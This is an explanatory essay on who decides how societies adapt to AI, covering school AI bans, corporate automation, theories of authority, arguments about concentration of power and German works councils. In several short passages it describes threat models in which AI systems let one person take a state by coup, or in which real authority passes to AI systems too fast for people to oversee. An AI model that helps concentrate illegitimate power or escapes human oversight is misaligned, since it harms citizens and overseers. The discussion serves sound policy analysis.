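# Who decides how societies adapt to AI, and whether that authority is shared or concentrated

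## What it means to hold authority over adaptation to AI

Adaptation to AI means the changes a society makes to its work, laws, infrastructure and institutions to live with AI, not changes to the AI systems themselves. No single body is in charge of it. School districts, employers, legislatures, courts, unions and AI companies each make some of the decisions, often without consulting one another. They differ widely in what entitles them to decide and in who can stop them.

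Decisions from the summer of 2026 show how wide the differences are. On 2 September, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and its schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on the use of generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content on request) by students through eighth grade. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's public school students (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Later that day, news emerged that Los Angeles had blocked the same kind of tool on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

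The second decision was made by a company, Uber. In July, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (Moon, 2026) reported that it was cutting those jobs in favour of AI.

The third belonged to Google, an AI developer. In August it opened its Gemini chatbot in Google Classroom to school students of all ages, after previously limiting it to those 18 and over. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) notes that other companies set different age limits. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school accounts, and administrators can turn it on only for students aged 13 or older. Anthropic bars minors from using its Claude chatbot.

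### Adaptation, and who runs it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation by where it acts in a five-step chain leading to harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Measures at the first two steps change or restrict the AI itself, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests. Adaptation acts on the last three steps and takes the technology and its spread as given.

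The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails aimed at particular employees. Without changing the AI model, a company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, which the paper classes as avoidance. It can also train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust the stolen files (remedy).

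The main argument for working at that end of the chain is that training AI models is getting cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, controls on AI development have to cover ever smaller developers, eventually perhaps private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think this is both impractical and undesirable.

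By this definition, the school bans are adaptation, or close to it, because the chatbots stay on the market and a district restricts their use in one setting. Uber's cuts fit a broader definition that includes seizing benefits as well as avoiding harm. Google's choice is not adaptation, because deciding who gets a system is a way of controlling its spread. It still matters here because it determines what schools have to adapt to and how long they have. For that reason, Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their strongest systems in stages.

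To adapt well, they argue, a society must keep repeating a cycle:

1. identify, forecast and assess the risks;
2. identify possible responses and assess those;
3. put the chosen responses into practice and measure whether they work.

The paper describes adaptation as something "society" does. It assigns tasks to governments, companies, academics and non-profits, and recommends that risk assessments consider the views of everyone with a stake, but it doesn't specify who decides when those views conflict. It lists poor shared understanding, weak institutions and lack of international coordination as possible obstacles to the third step, but not disputes over who has the authority to decide. That omission is reasonable in a paper about types of intervention, but it leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to know what will happen, because the first two steps involve many judgements about which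 harms count and what is worth giving up to avoid them.

New York produced two versions of its school AI policy in six months. The children and the technology were much the same, but the two versions gave the decision about student use to different people. Draft guidelines in March sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green, and put nearly all student use under yellow, which left the choice to individual teachers. After a backlash from parents, Samuels conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". The September policy took the choice away from teachers in the lower grades.

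Even when a country's readiness for AI can be measured, someone has to choose the standard for judging it. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI risks, how well it could cope with a shock and how well it is preparing for the longer term. When they tried the method on Australia, they could not easily tell whether the country's resilience was adequate, because there was no agreed standard. They also accept that such a framework "is not fully neutral".

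### The right to decide and the ability to decide

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given question, such as whether to automate a task. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard treatment in economics, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Formal authority can come from owning an asset, from a contract or corporate charter, from custom or from law. Different people often hold the two kinds of authority, usually because one has information the other lacks.

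Suppose the head of a customer service department must approve any plan to hand enquiries over to an AI system. A team of analysts, using a separate AI tool, studies the options and recommends one. She can overrule them. Her best option would be worth 100 to her. The analysts' favourite is worth 60 to her on average, because they also care about other things, such as how easy the plan is to carry out. She is busy, so she has a 10 per cent chance of learning enough to judge the options herself, while the analysts have a 90 per cent chance.

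Aghion and Tirole write her expected return, before the cost of her own study, as

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where E is her chance of being informed, e is the analysts' chance, B is the value of her preferred plan, and α is the fraction of that value she gets from theirs. With the numbers above this comes to 10 + 48.6 = 58.6. In 81 cases out of 100 she approves whatever the analysts propose. In 10 she imposes her own choice, and in the other 9 nobody knows enough to propose anything. She has the right to overrule in every one of them. She rarely uses it, because a plan picked blind might do serious damage and a bare refusal gets her nothing, while approval gets her 60 on average.

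If she studied harder and raised her chance of being informed to 50 per cent, her return would rise to 77, provided the analysts kept up their effort. They probably would not, because they gain less from investigating the more often she overrules them. If their chance of being informed fell to 70 per cent, her return would be 71, which is 12.4 more than where she started. If the burden of the extra study is greater than that gain, she does better to stay uninformed and sign.

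The model is from 1997 and does not include AI, but an AI tool plausibly widens the gap between e and E. If the analysts cannot check the tool's output either, they rely on it as their manager relies on them, and some of the real authority shifts to whoever built or configured the tool.

It still matters whom a firm allows to override an AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) sketches two manufacturers with the same AI. In one, supervisors receive its recommendations and pass down instructions. In the other, workers on the floor see the recommendations and may reject them. The paper credits the second firm with better results, but the pair is an illustration, and only 14 of the 120 papers in the accompanying review bear directly on who holds decision authority. The paper also links an AI's better information to *formal* authority, the right to decide. This reverses Aghion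 and Tirole's model, in which a subordinate who knows more gains control over decisions without gaining the right to make them.

In Los Angeles, the officials with formal authority over the schools did not make the decision about AI. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority, in the spirit of the elected school board's unanimous June vote to limit screen time. Board member Kelly Gonez had thought the previous year's policy still applied, which let older students use AI after lessons in digital literacy. Another member, Nick Melvoin, said the decision "didn't really come from the board". Neither objected to the moratorium itself. Unlike the manager in the worked example, who gets a proposal to sign, these board members learned of the decision at a committee meeting, when the block was already in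 place.

Aghion and Tirole also list urgency among the things that shift control away from whoever holds the right to decide, and Google's change to Classroom is an example. The new feature reached only districts that had already allowed students some access to Google's AI tools, and those districts could switch Gemini off. But they had to decide almost at once, without their usual vetting, as the education researcher Justin Reich complained to Jiang. If they didn't act in time, Google's default setting applied. Google says it announced the plan in June, but the principal of one Ohio high school learned of it from a news story.

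Even a timely ban on AI may not be fully enforceable. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district could do little more than tell students not to interact with the AI-written summary that Google Search now puts above its results. Victor Lee of Stanford told Klein that generative AI is now "hard to disentangle" from ordinary software. The district has the right to ban AI, but its ability to enforce a ban depends in good part on its software suppliers.

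### Power to act and power over others

Philosophers distinguish power *to*, the ability to get something done, from power *over*, a relation between parties. A has power over B if A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, by changing B's prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that power *to* mostly raises questions about fair shares, while power *over* raises questions of its own. For example, Uber's AI gives the company power to answer customers with fewer people, and the layoffs are an exercise of power over the people who lost their jobs. Generous severance pay might share the gains fairly, but those employees would still have had no say in what happened to them.

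Lazar measures power over others by its degree (how much A can do to B), its scope (how much of B's life it touches) and its concentration (how many people are in B's position). The Los Angeles moratorium affects a great many people but has a narrow scope, since the district has no policy yet on what students do with AI on their own devices. Concentration of authority, a related idea, instead describes a state in which few actors hold many important decision rights, or one actor holds a right that others cannot check. Some writers expect AI to push societies toward that state, but that claim needs a separate argument.

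### When a decision is contestable

Power over others is not wrong in itself, as teachers' power over pupils shows. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that the wrong is domination, the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, meaning at will and without being forced to take that person's interests into account. In the standard example, a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes. A law can restrict people without dominating them, provided they can effectively contest it. Pettit thought this requires a decision based on reasons that a challenger can attack, a channel for the challenge, and a forum that gives it a proper hearing.

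A decision is contestable if people can challenge it through a procedure that can change or reverse it. New York's March draft is a hard case. abc7NY's *New York City schools announce AI guidelines for educators, school leaders* reports that families, teachers and school leaders had 45 days to send comments. This gave them a consultation right, meaning they could be informed and heard but could not block the draft. The draft fell because the chancellor gave way, but the chancellor could have read the comments and kept it. Parents got what many of them wanted, but in Pettit's terms they were relying partly on the chancellor's goodwill. Elections are a firmer but slower way to challenge decisions. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, as Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported.

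A decision can be disputed without being contestable, because people may disagree with it loudly for years while no body can overturn it. The Los Angeles moratorium is nearly the opposite case, since the board could overturn it but so far hardly anyone there wants to. Economists use the word differently. In the theory that William Baumol and colleagues developed around 1980, a "contestable market" is one that rivals can enter and leave at little cost, so the threat of a newcomer restrains even a monopolist. A market for classroom chatbots could be perfectly contestable in that sense and still give a fourteen-year-old no way to challenge a decision.

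Contestability has drawbacks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people who expect others to overrule them put less work into finding good options. Challenges also take time, so an institution that must adapt quickly has some reason to want fewer of them. This is why arguments for adapting quickly often conflict with arguments for giving more people a say.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to an organisation one is unhappy with. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere, an employee resigns or a family changes schools. Voice means staying and trying to change things by complaint, protest or vote. Each can give people leverage, the ability to make things harder for whoever decides. The two can also work against each other. Hirschman worried that when the parents who care most about quality move their children to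 private schools, the public schools lose their most effective critics.

Neither is equally available to everyone. A school district that dislikes Gemini can switch it off, though giving up Google Classroom as well would be a much bigger step. The people Uber laid off can't pressure the company by threatening to leave.

### Five questions to ask of any decision

1. Who decides, on paper and in practice?
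2. On what basis: ownership, contract, charter, law, or simply having acted first?
3. Who can object?
4. With what effect? The answer may be anything from a hearing to a veto, which is a right to stop a decision until one agrees or an arbiter rules.
5. Can the decision be undone?

In Los Angeles, administrators decided on the moratorium, relying on a board policy about something else. Parents can object and be heard, and the board can overrule the decision. The moratorium is formally easy to undo, and a committee is due to send the board its recommendations on AI by the end of the 2026-27 school year, according to K-12 Dive. New York's school district blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, and by May its chancellor was ready to embrace it. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either district tries a similar reversal now, so the lasting policy may be harder to loosen in practice. Uber's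 decision is also hard to undo, because even if the company advertises the jobs again, the people who held them may have gone elsewhere.

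## The argument that AI will concentrate authority, and the case against it

New York's parents got the school district's AI policy changed because the chancellor, who works for an elected mayor, had reason to care what they thought. Several writers expect AI to wear such reasons away. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. Governments and companies heed ordinary people partly because they need their labour, taxes and cooperation.
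2. AI reduces that need.
3. Formal rights, such as the vote, weaken when people have no leverage to back them up.
4. The leverage passes to whoever controls computing power, AI models and capital.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people through two channels. The explicit channel is people voting, striking or refusing to buy. The implicit channel is the need for human work and judgement to get anything done. They think the implicit channel may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it missing. If AI takes over the work, both channels weaken. Companies that grow rich on AI can also spend the money on political influence and use that influence to grow richer, and nobody has to plan any of this.

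Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) named their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer and worse-governed populations than one would expect. They argue that once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any job a person can) earns the money, neither states nor companies will have a financial incentive to educate or pay people. Parents may still want a human teacher, but no one with money would have a reason to fund the school.

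In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route to concentrated authority. So far, anyone seizing a state has needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer people. They think the danger grows if those systems obey one person or if only a small group has the most capable ones.

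Kasy's argument in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (2025) rests on who controls the technology and does not depend on the claim about jobs. AI systems maximise some measurable objective, and whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses that objective. For example, an employer can use AI to screen out applicants who seem likely to join a union, whether or not AI has replaced any workers.

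These writers disagree about who ends up in charge. Kasy sees conflicts between groups of people, and wants those whom an AI system affects to have a say in its objectives. Kulveit and colleagues think a good deal of power may pass to the AI systems, because the work will be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some of today's AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises, and building checks and balances among all four. Uber's layoffs and Google's change to Classroom fit Kasy's description better, because a company made the choice in both cases.

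### Why institutions heed ordinary people

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government to what states needed from their subjects. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. *The Intelligence Curse* adds a much older example. A small elite in chariots dominated because bronze was too scarce for anyone else to fight with it. Power spread out again with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm large armies of ordinary men.

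Oil comes closer to a test, because it gives a government money it does not have to collect from its citizens. Political scientists call governments that rely on such income rentier states. In the 1980s some political scientists reversed the American revolutionaries' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

Most of the statistical evidence supports them, at least for countries that are already autocracies. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. Ross also cites a meta-analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 papers and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

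One possible objection is that the causation runs the other way, with autocrats pumping more oil. Ross answers that oil companies avoid badly governed countries, so without a curse we would expect to find *less* oil in them.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any political resource curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers became democratic, and in some places oil may even have helped new democracies become stable. Smith and Waldner also think the small Gulf principalities distort the statistics through survivorship bias, which arises when a sample includes only the cases that lasted. When they correct for it, they find no curse. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, acknowledges that even scholars who believe in the curse don't agree on how it works. This makes the lesson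 harder to apply to AI, because it applies only if the same mechanism operates there.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much factors other than resource income matter. Each country had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality was 263 in 1971 and still 109 in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, think Oman's ruler built a welfare state because he faced a credible threat of revolt. If so, Omanis had leverage that did not come from paying taxes.

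The other pair is Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a state investment fund, over $300,000 for each citizen, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

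So the research on oil suggests only that governments with independent income can ignore people who never had much say. It gives little reason to think that citizens of established democracies lose their say, and the argument about AI depends on that broader claim. However, Norway's government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, ministries and oil platforms. Its democracy has therefore survived only a partial loss of citizens' leverage over the government, and no country has yet experienced anything like a total loss.

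### How much AI reduces the need for people

Labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could lower it, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do harder ones, but AI may be able to do those too. Firms that keep people in charge would then lose out to firms that do not. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow labour law when they employ people, while few comparable rules apply to AI. If workers expect AI to take a job, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

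Government budgets would feel this directly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a state can raise by taxing labour, as a share of the whole economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how far taxable labour income shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share is 40 per cent, roughly the US level, the ceiling is 46 per cent of the economy. If capital's share rose to 80 per cent, the ceiling would fall to 18 per cent, far less than most rich countries' governments spend. Irwin and colleagues propose making up some of the difference with a surcharge on AI use, which each country would collect where people use the system, not where the company hosts it. The surcharge might rescue the budget, but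 it would not restore workers' leverage, because the state would then depend on sales of AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that these changes will come slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people and organisations change their habits to use it. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and many people to move into jobs supervising AI.

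The evidence from late 2026 is mixed for Narayanan and Kapoor. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) says Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions that month. This change is much faster than the history of electricity would suggest. But an AI company's own software development is about the easiest setting for adopting AI, and Anthropic's engineers now direct and review the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

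Driverless cars seem to fit their account better. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. By the company's own analysis, they have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A California regulator nevertheless barred them from freeways in November, after several drove into a construction closure.

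The need for human work therefore seems to be falling fast in some kinds of computer work and much more slowly where an error can kill someone. Forecasts of where this ends also assume that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. If millions of people saw their jobs disappearing, they might well interrupt that progress.

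Slow adoption is little comfort by itself. Irwin and colleagues point to Engels' pause, the period from about 1790 to 1830 when output per British worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. New work eventually came, but a weaver who lost his trade at 25 could have waited most of his life for it.

### Rights without leverage

If AI takes over most of the work, Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens to go on voting and politicians to go on passing laws, but the politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. Real authority would shift to the AI systems, even though politicians kept their formal powers. The state could also more easily ignore people, because it would no longer depend on their taxes, could break up protests before they started, and would have few humans in its security forces who might refuse an order.

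Pensioners are an obvious difficulty for this view. Few of them work and most could not strike effectively, yet governments in rich democracies treat them with great care because they vote. Their formal right to vote seems to protect them without much economic leverage behind it. A defender of the argument can reply that most adults in these societies still work, and that workers expect to be old one day. Both points are true, but they imply that a right can draw its strength from much more than its holder's usefulness to the state.

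Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people can delegate work to AI without being disempowered, as long as they keep effective decision rights, have something to replace the system with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. These conditions can be checked in particular cases. A city that lets an AI system assess benefit claims has kept control if it can still go back to human assessors. If it has dismissed them all and nobody remembers how the rules work, its right to cancel the contract gives it little control.

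AI might even increase people's leverage. According to *Agentic Inequality* (2025), AI agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now give up on the paperwork, and could help small campaign groups draft policy proposals. But the paper predicts that this will depend on who gets the agents. If the rich have better ones, and public offices start to design their services around them, people without an agent will be worse off than before.

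Writers disagree about the effect of AI even in autocracies, where one would expect it to help the ruler most. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if the ruler can control them, will not build up rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer run, because they govern through fear of punishment and appeals to loyalty and sacrifice, none of which works on an autonomous AI agent. These states would also have to manage a growing number of redundant and angry citizens. The disagreement is about whether rulers can control their AI systems. Citizens gain little either way, because a ruler's loss of control over an AI system does not give citizens control of it.

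Timing may matter more than any of this. Norway built its institutions before it found oil. Workers and voters in 2026 still have most of the leverage they had ten years ago, and can use it to write protections into law and contracts. Irwin and colleagues also want governments to pass AI taxes early, while governments still have an incentive to look after people.

### Who controls the inputs

*The Intelligence Curse* grew partly out of an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which argued that AI able to replace labour makes existing powers "more effective and entrenched". In that essay, capital includes factories and data centres as well as money. Whoever owns this capital when labour loses its value has the leverage that workers used to have.

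Kasy explains why so few companies own the ones that matter for AI. He cites an equation that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to the results of training many language models:

L = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L₀

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of its parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the amount of training data, L₀ is the error that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. Because the exponents are small, reducing the error takes large increases in model size and data. A developer needs a model nearly 8 times as large to halve the part of the error that depends on model size, and about 12 times as much data to halve the part that depends on data. The computing power required is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so halving the whole avoidable error takes about 90 times as much.

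Companies responded by spending so much that, Kasy says, they shut out everyone without a commercial backer. OpenAI alone had raised $57.9 billion by July 2025. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023.

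Sales are concentrated too. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models. Irwin and colleagues observe that the leading developers are nearly all American or Chinese, and that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips. People in the rest of the world cannot vote for any government with direct authority over a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable models).

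Kasy thinks that giving each person control over their own data cannot keep these companies in check. His example is a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from its customers' records. The insurer can protect the identity of everyone who contributes, so that each of them loses nothing by sharing. Once it has learned the pattern, it can refuse cover to anyone who fits, including people who never shared anything. The harm comes from what the insurer learns about people in general, and no individual can prevent that by withholding their own data, which is one reason to bargain over data collectively.

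### Prices, open models and competition law

The cost of building the best model has risen, while the cost of using a model of any given quality has fallen sharply. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

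The same equation that makes leadership so expensive also helps followers. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power has an avoidable error only about 40 per cent higher, if it divides that power well between model size and data. Many followers also give away their models' trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. The best of these open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. A company cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a supplier cannot cut off a hospital or a small country that runs its own copy. These users still need chips, and they depend on someone choosing to release the next version.

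The market is concentrated, but its leaders' positions are not very secure. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from half in 2023 to 27 per cent two years later.

Competition authorities have done a little to keep it that way. In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. A year later he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he forbade exclusive distribution deals, including deals for its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Britain's competition authority spent more than a year considering Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and concluded in March 2025 that it had no grounds for a merger investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Merger law applied only if one firm had gained enough control over another, and AI companies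 often work together through investments and computing contracts. Kasy suggests making digital platforms work with one another, as telephone networks do, so that people can leave one without losing their contacts.

All of this weakens the claim that a few companies will hold the leverage, but competition between AI companies doesn't give workers more say over automation. If a model becomes 750 times cheaper to run, its owner has less power over customers, but those customers have more reason to use it in place of staff. Five labs competing hard may automate a call centre sooner than a monopolist would. Antitrust law protects buyers and rivals, so it doesn't protect most of the people affected by an automation decision.

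### The case for central authority

Some people worry more that too many actors will have powerful AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the underlying argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons from common materials. Even if almost everyone had behaved well, a few people could have destroyed cities. He argues that only very effective policing and stronger global governance could keep civilisation safe in such a world. Bostrom does not claim that we live in that world, and he recognises that such powers could lead to tyranny.

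AI fits the argument well. If the price of a given capability really does fall 13-fold a year, criminals will soon be able to afford dangerous capabilities that only a few labs can afford today. Open-weight release makes it even harder to keep these capabilities from people who would misuse them, because users can remove the safeguards. On this view, someone has to be able to block dangerous capabilities early, on everyone's behalf.

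Experts worry about both dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The panel put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5 per cent if current practices continued. It also ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, and thought its chance of causing a catastrophe would stay above 10 per cent even with practical countermeasures. These figures are averages of opinion, and the panel's definition of catastrophe covers very different events, but they suggest that neither worry is eccentric.

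Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely, but they admit that this helps people who would misuse it. They also recognise that fear of misuse gives governments a reason to centralise AI, which could stop its spread altogether. They propose strengthening society's defences first, so that wide access becomes safe enough to allow. This is what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, and it has the same weakness, which is that defences take time to build and attacks require fewer and fewer resources in the meantime.

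The alternative, in which a single careful actor holds the most powerful systems, has a worse problem. *The Intelligence Curse* points out that if that actor or its successor turns out to be corrupt, nobody has any recourse. This is also close to the situation that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear most. But central authority can be checked. A licensing agency can hold a great deal of authority and still have to give reasons, answer to a court and ask a legislature for its budget, so people can contest its decisions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues borrow from the separation of powers and federalism for this reason. The case for central authority is strongest for the few capabilities that could kill large numbers of people. It does not justify letting the same body, or the same company, decide who may automate a call centre.

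### What each side should expect

If the concentration argument is right, we would expect a right to a say over AI to give people about as much influence as their usefulness does. Dockworkers would win good terms while ports cannot run without them, and writers would find it harder to do so as AI writes better. Residents would be able to stop a data centre only where the company has few other sites. Authors would get little because the companies have already copied their books. When a frontier lab and a government disagree, one of them would get its way, and nobody else would have a real part in the decision. A lab would set aside its charter when following it would keep the company from getting its investors' money.

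If critics of the concentration argument are right, legal rights should hold up even for people with little economic leverage. Courts and elections should reverse some important decisions, and a customer turned away by one lab should soon find another. If a lab holds back its strongest model, someone else should release a similar one within a few months. Supporters of central authority would also expect that release, but they would consider it a failure.

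Many outcomes are consistent with both positions. Both sides expect a strike to succeed when no machine can yet replace the workers, so its success is weak evidence for either. If a German works council blocked a system its employer badly wanted, on behalf of staff whom the system could easily replace, that would be real evidence against the concentration argument. A council that kept all its legal powers but never managed to change anything would be evidence for the argument.

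## German works councils: a legal right to a say over AI at work

German law gives employees a say over AI even if they cannot strike or find another job. The employees of a workplace can elect a committee, the works council (*Betriebsrat*), and the employer needs its agreement before introducing some kinds of technology. Such arrangements are called codetermination. They make Germany a good place to check whether a legal right still protects people who are easy to replace.

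### Board seats and works councils

Codetermination has two layers. The upper layer is the supervisory board, which in large German companies appoints and oversees the managers. Employees elect a third of its members in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and half in larger ones. Even when employees elect half, the chair normally comes from the shareholders' side and has a second vote in a tie. Employee members will hear early about a large AI investment and can argue against it, but the shareholders can outvote them.

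Works councils are the lower layer, and each deals with a particular workplace. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001) lets employees elect one wherever there are at least five permanent staff. A call centre with 600 employees would elect 11 members for four years. The council is separate from the trade unions and cannot call a strike or give orders to managers. Its influence comes mainly from its rights under the Act, which are limited to consultation on some subjects and include a veto on others.

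### One AI system, from plan to deadlock

Suppose the managers of that call centre want software that assigns each call to an agent and scores how the agent handled it. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, lists more than a dozen rights that such a project might trigger, five of which matter most here.

Section 90 of the Act applies first. Managers must tell the council about a planned system before they decide on it, explain what it does and how it will affect staff, and then discuss those effects with the council. If managers withhold this information, the council can get it through a labour court, but it cannot use Section 90 to stop the purchase.

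Few council members can judge a scoring model themselves, so an expert can help them use their formal authority in practice. Section 80 lets a council bring one in at the employer's expense. The council ordinarily has to show that it needs an expert, but since the Works Council Modernisation Act came into force in 2021, the law has presumed the need whenever a council has to assess AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details of the appointment. Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021) described the reform as strengthening the councils' already strong position.

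The veto is in section 87(1) no. 6, which covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labour Court has long held that a device only has to be capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, concedes that the paragraph covers any AI system that makes monitoring possible in theory. Software that scores every call clearly qualifies, so managers need the council's agreement before they switch it on. If they go ahead without it, the council can ask a court to suspend the software's use.

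A council can usually attach conditions to its approval. It might accept the software on condition that supervisors see only team averages, that the company deletes recordings after 30 days, and that no manager disciplines anyone based on a score alone. The two sides write these terms into a works agreement, which binds the employer directly. An individual employee cannot waive the protections without the council's consent. Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice, but on subjects where the council has a veto, the old terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

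A year later, the company may want to use the scores to choose whom to transfer or dismiss. Section 95 requires the council's agreement to guidelines for selecting people, including guidelines that an AI system draws up. Covington gives the example of a tool that filters employees for redundancy. A general assistant that summarises documents, such as Microsoft Copilot, would typically not fall under this section. But AI applications for personnel departments now cover almost every stage of employment, according to *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026) by the digital industry association Bitkom.

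If managers and the council cannot agree on the scoring software, either of them can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an impartial chair. If they can't, a labour court appoints one. With two members a side, a typical dispute would go like this:

1. The four members vote without the chair and split two against two.
2. They resume the discussion.
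3. They vote again, and this time the chair votes too.

The board's ruling replaces the agreement that the two sides failed to reach. The board can approve the software with conditions that neither side proposed. If some members boycott the board, the chair and the members who attend can decide without them. Either side has two weeks to appeal to a labour court on the ground that the board exceeded its powers.

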